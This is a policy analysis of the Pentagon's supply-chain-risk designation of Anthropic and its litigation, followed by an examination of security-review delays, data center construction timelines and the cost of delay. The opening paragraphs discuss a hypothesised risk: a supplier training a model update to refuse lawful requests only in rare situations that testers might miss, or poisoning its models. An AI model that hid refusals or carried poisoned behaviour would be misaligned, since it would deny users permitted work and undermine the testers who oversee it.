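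Part of the disagreement is technical. Almost no public evidence supports the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle. But a supplier can clearly influence the next version of its model. Training could make that version refuse certain requests, whether or not the supplier intended it to. If it refused only in unusual situations, the Pentagon's testers might not discover the problem before a real operation.

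That danger exists with every company that trains a model and keeps its methods private. It would justify strict testing of all their models, and a contract term letting the Pentagon keep an approved version until the replacement passes. Such a term would largely address the majority's concern about updates, because the Pentagon would need the old model only until it had a satisfactory new one or had changed suppliers. The term would not settle what the military may do with the model.

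The Pentagon has a reason to treat Anthropic differently from its competitors. Anthropic had said which lawful missions it did not want Claude to carry out, and had trained earlier models to refuse work it opposed. A commander could reasonably wonder whether a later version would refuse those missions too. But Lin found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on military systems.

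All this gives the Pentagon good grounds for choosing another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed that. Amodei offered more than once to help with the change. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government unhappy with a model can decline to buy it instead of using a label typically reserved for companies from adversary countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

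The best practical argument for a designation is that Claude would remain in products the Pentagon gets from other contractors if the department only stopped buying it directly. Lin replied that ordinary purchasing rules already seem able to handle risky subcontractors, and that Michael never raised the problem in his memo. The department could also have banned Claude in particular contracts, starting with weapons and intelligence systems. That would have taken longer, but it would have focused the restriction on systems where a refusal could lead to deaths.

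A designation does much more damage to the supplier than a lost contract. Anthropic estimated that if all the government's measures took effect, its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers would fall by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by billions of dollars. The government's lawyers have since described a much narrower ban than Hegseth's post did. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the lawyers told the California court that the Section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even as a general tool to write software for a national security system.

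That concession is odd on security grounds. If Anthropic really might poison its models, code that Claude writes for a weapons system would be one of the biggest concerns.

### Where the case stands

The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. According to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend it while the case was pending. The court contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing military technology during a war.

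On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, backed the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

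The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch, which is a small sample. Lin's decision can also be appealed. For now, Claude is excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, but Lin's ruling leaves civilian agencies free to use it.

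## How long security review takes, and what the delay costs

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk only a week after issuing an ultimatum. But the usual complaint from companies that want an export license or approval for a foreign investment is that officials take too long. These companies typically wait two or three months, which is short compared with the time it takes to get power to a data center, but some have waited more than a year.

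### Export licenses

BIS processed about 30,500 export license applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average. Its annual report presents this as quick, given the 90-day legal benchmark and a 43-day government shutdown that autumn. Critics compare it with the 38-day average in fiscal 2023. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators blamed delays partly on the Commerce Department's loss of roughly 20% of its staff. Poor planning may also have contributed. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS grew from 403 to 585 funded positions between 2013 and 2024 without a long-term workforce plan.

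These averages cover every kind of controlled product. Reviews of chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

The official average also leaves out applications that are still waiting. If BIS approved 95 routine applications in 40 days each and left five pending for two years, it would report an average of 40 days. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), some companies reported waits of one to two years, and 56% said comparable licenses used to take one to three months. The council's members want to sell to China, so they have an interest in faster approval. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* also found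 waits far above the official average, though its sample leans toward semiconductor exports.

CSIS describes a procedure in which other agencies have 30 days to comment on an application and senior committees settle any disagreement. The clock can stop for only a few reasons, such as waiting for the applicant to answer a question. An application that takes two years must have either stalled on the applicant's side or run far past the government's deadline, so careful examination doesn't explain the wait very well.

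### Investment reviews

In 2025, CFIUS cleared 67% of the deals it considered in the first stage, not counting days when shutdowns paused the review period. But Kirkland's *CFIUS at 50* (2026) calculates that almost a quarter of full notices run past 90 days and have to be refiled. Starting with a declaration, the short form, can also cause delays. CFIUS asked for a full notice after 26% of declarations, up from 15% in 2024, and Kirkland says this typically adds several months.

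The shutdown pauses, at more than 120 days, were longer than an ordinary review and investigation combined, so the lack of a federal budget must have delayed some deals more than the security questions did.

Many American campuses need neither approval. An American company that builds in Texas with its own money and buys its chips from Nvidia may have no foreign investor for CFIUS to examine and no export to license.

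### Power, equipment and construction

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 24 months for a large American data center, the average of 18 months for a site that generates its own power and 30 months for one that waits for a grid connection. Both figures exclude the earliest work on land and permits, as well as the additional year or so the site then needs to reach full capacity.

| Step in the United States | Typical time |
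|---|---|
| Export license, 2025 average | 2 months |
| CFIUS review with an investigation, 2025 average | just under 3 months |
| First computing, with power generated on site | 18 months |
| First computing, with power from the grid | 30 months |
| Delivery of a large transformer | more than 2 years, sometimes 5 |
| Delivery of a large gas turbine | 2 to 3 years or more |
| Connecting a new power plant to the grid | 30 months for approval, then 35 to start operating |

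Many of these waits overlap, so the total wait is shorter than their sum. For example, a developer can order a transformer while crews are still pouring foundations. The equipment shortages are fairly new. Before the pandemic, large transformers took about a year to arrive. GE Vernova, one of the biggest turbine makers, says it has sold out through 2028.

Some requests in the queue for power don't reflect real demand. Developers may propose the same project to several utilities before choosing a site, which Sofi notes can lead grid planners to count it more than once. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two thirds of data center power requests disappear when developers have to pay to keep their place.

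### The November votes

Local voters can ban data centers as well as delay them. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local contests on November 3, 2026. They approved 27 restrictive or critical measures, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 measures that would have helped data centers or expressed support for them. In the remaining contest, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a proposed review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

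Nine of the 40 results were only advisory. The towns were also not a random sample, since a measure tends to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a fight. But opposition seems to extend well beyond those towns, at least in Ohio, which had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

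Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, a fortieth of the power a one-gigawatt campus would use. Voters worried about electricity, water, land and noise, so a developer could satisfy federal security officials and still lose these votes. The developer can look for another town, but it may have to start again on land, permits and a grid connection.

### The Senate's permitting bill

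On November 19 the Senate voted 62 to 33 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reports that the bill would make data centers pay for the energy they use and shorten reviews of power plants, transmission lines and other energy projects, some of which face delays of a decade or more. The Defense Production Act determinations made in April did not address permits.

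Environmental groups object that the bill would weaken protections and make it harder for communities to challenge projects. Oregon's two senators sought a ban on data centers on public land, which could have blocked the Energy Department's leases, but the Senate passed the bill without it. The House approved a narrower version in 2025 and still has to act on the Senate's.

Cutting the 30-month wait for a grid-powered site by even a tenth would save three months, while abolishing the average export license review would save two. The bill won't speed up transformer deliveries, however, and it offers no obvious help to a developer whose town has banned the building.

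### What a day of delay costs

Delay is most expensive when a company has paid for equipment that it can't use yet. Its lenders and investors still expect a return, and the chips lose value as better ones come out. A simple estimate is:

*daily cost = idle capital × (yearly cost of capital + yearly loss of value) ÷ 365*

Suppose $40 billion of equipment sits idle, capital costs 10% a year and the equipment loses 20% of its value a year. The delay then costs $12 billion a year. That is about $33 million a day, or about $3 billion for 90 days. These are round numbers and don't describe a real site.

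Published figures give a lower estimate. A gigawatt campus costs about $30 billion, including $20 billion for computing hardware. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that capital costs a big technology company 6% a year after inflation and that chips last four years. On those assumptions, a finished but idle campus costs $1.8 billion a year in capital and $5 billion in lost hardware value. That comes to about $19 million a day, or $1.7 billion for 90 days.

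Their own, much more detailed model gives a similar cost for a three-month delay: $178 million for a 100-megawatt site, or about $1.8 billion per gigawatt if costs rise in proportion to capacity. The agreement is only weak confirmation because both calculations use Epoch AI's construction costs. For a one-year delay, the model gives $5.5 billion per gigawatt, less than four times the three-month figure, partly because it counts cash year by year.

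A developer could fairly object that these estimates are too low. At current rental prices, a gigawatt of new chips running at full capacity would bring in nearly $2 billion a month, or $6 billion over 90 days. Phillips-Robins and colleagues treat delayed revenue mainly as money that arrives later, which makes sense if the company can also buy its chips later. If the chips are already installed and aging, much of that revenue is permanently lost. Even then, $6 billion is an upper limit, because a new site takes about a year to fill.

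### When review costs nothing

The formula applies only to days when the review is the last thing holding up the site. If power will reach a campus in month 24 and the developer applies for an export license in month 12, an average two-month review ends in month 14 and costs nothing. Even a year-long review would end just as the power came on. But if the developer applies in month 23, the same review keeps the campus idle for a month and costs about $570 million.

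In Abu Dhabi, the review seems to have finished in time, since the Commerce Department approved the first large batch of chips about a year before Khazna finished the first two buildings.

A delay also costs less when the review happens early, because chips arrive near the end of construction. If a developer has spent only $2 billion on land and foundations, a 90-day pause costs about $30 million at a 6% cost of capital, less than a fiftieth of what it would cost at a finished site.

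Companies can't always apply early. CFIUS needs an actual deal to review, and a data center's developer may not know who the tenants will be until the site is nearly ready. A new rule can also apply to sites that are already running, as the November rule on chip rentals did. If Congress succeeds in speeding up power projects, slow security reviews will matter more, because there will be less time to finish them before the power is ready. OpenAI's site in Abilene had power for its first phase after 13 months, so a year-long license review would have had to start almost immediately to finish by then.

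### How much risk a review has to remove

Suppose a theft or act of sabotage would cause $100 billion of damage. To pay for itself, a review that costs $3 billion has to cut the probability of that loss by three percentage points, for example from 10% to 7%. A review that costs $1.7 billion, the figure calculated for a gigawatt site, has to cut it by 1.7 points. A review that costs $30 million because it happens early has to cut it by only 0.03 points.

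The $100 billion figure is also illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. If only $10 billion were at stake, the $3 billion review would have to cut the risk by 30 percentage points to be worth its cost, which paperwork is unlikely to do. A site that runs only an older model may have no more than $10 billion to lose.

Nobody has good figures for how much a review reduces the risk. A review probably does little if nobody checks whether the parties keep the promises they made. CFIUS was monitoring 234 security agreements in 2025 but made only 40 site visits, down from 79 the year before. Kirkland thinks government shutdowns are a more likely reason for the drop than a change of policy.

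Waiting does not by itself add security. An application that waits 60 days for a two-day review is no safer than one that gets the same review immediately. Hiring more staff would cost little compared with the delay. According to GAO, BIS's annual funding grew by $97 million between 2013 and 2024, and an idle gigawatt campus would lose that much in about five days.

### What the model leaves out

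The formula treats a delay as a known number of days. Lenders can plan for a review that always takes 90 days, but they will struggle to plan for one that takes two months for most applicants and two years for a few. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that delays can force companies to renegotiate their financing or make a deal collapse. A company might therefore prefer a slower review with a firm deadline.

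It also leaves out the cost of adding security after construction. Rebuilding a network or separating two tenants' machines might require shutting down part of the site, and shutting down a full gigawatt for a month could lose nearly $2 billion in revenue. That is more than the estimated $1.7 billion for a 90-day delay before opening.

The largest omission is the effect on the public. A company bears only part of the damage when someone steals its model, so it will want less review than the public needs. The company's loss from a delay can also overstate the public's loss, because a customer who can't use one data center may rent from a competitor. But if computing power is scarce everywhere, the customer may have no alternative, and useful work will be delayed.
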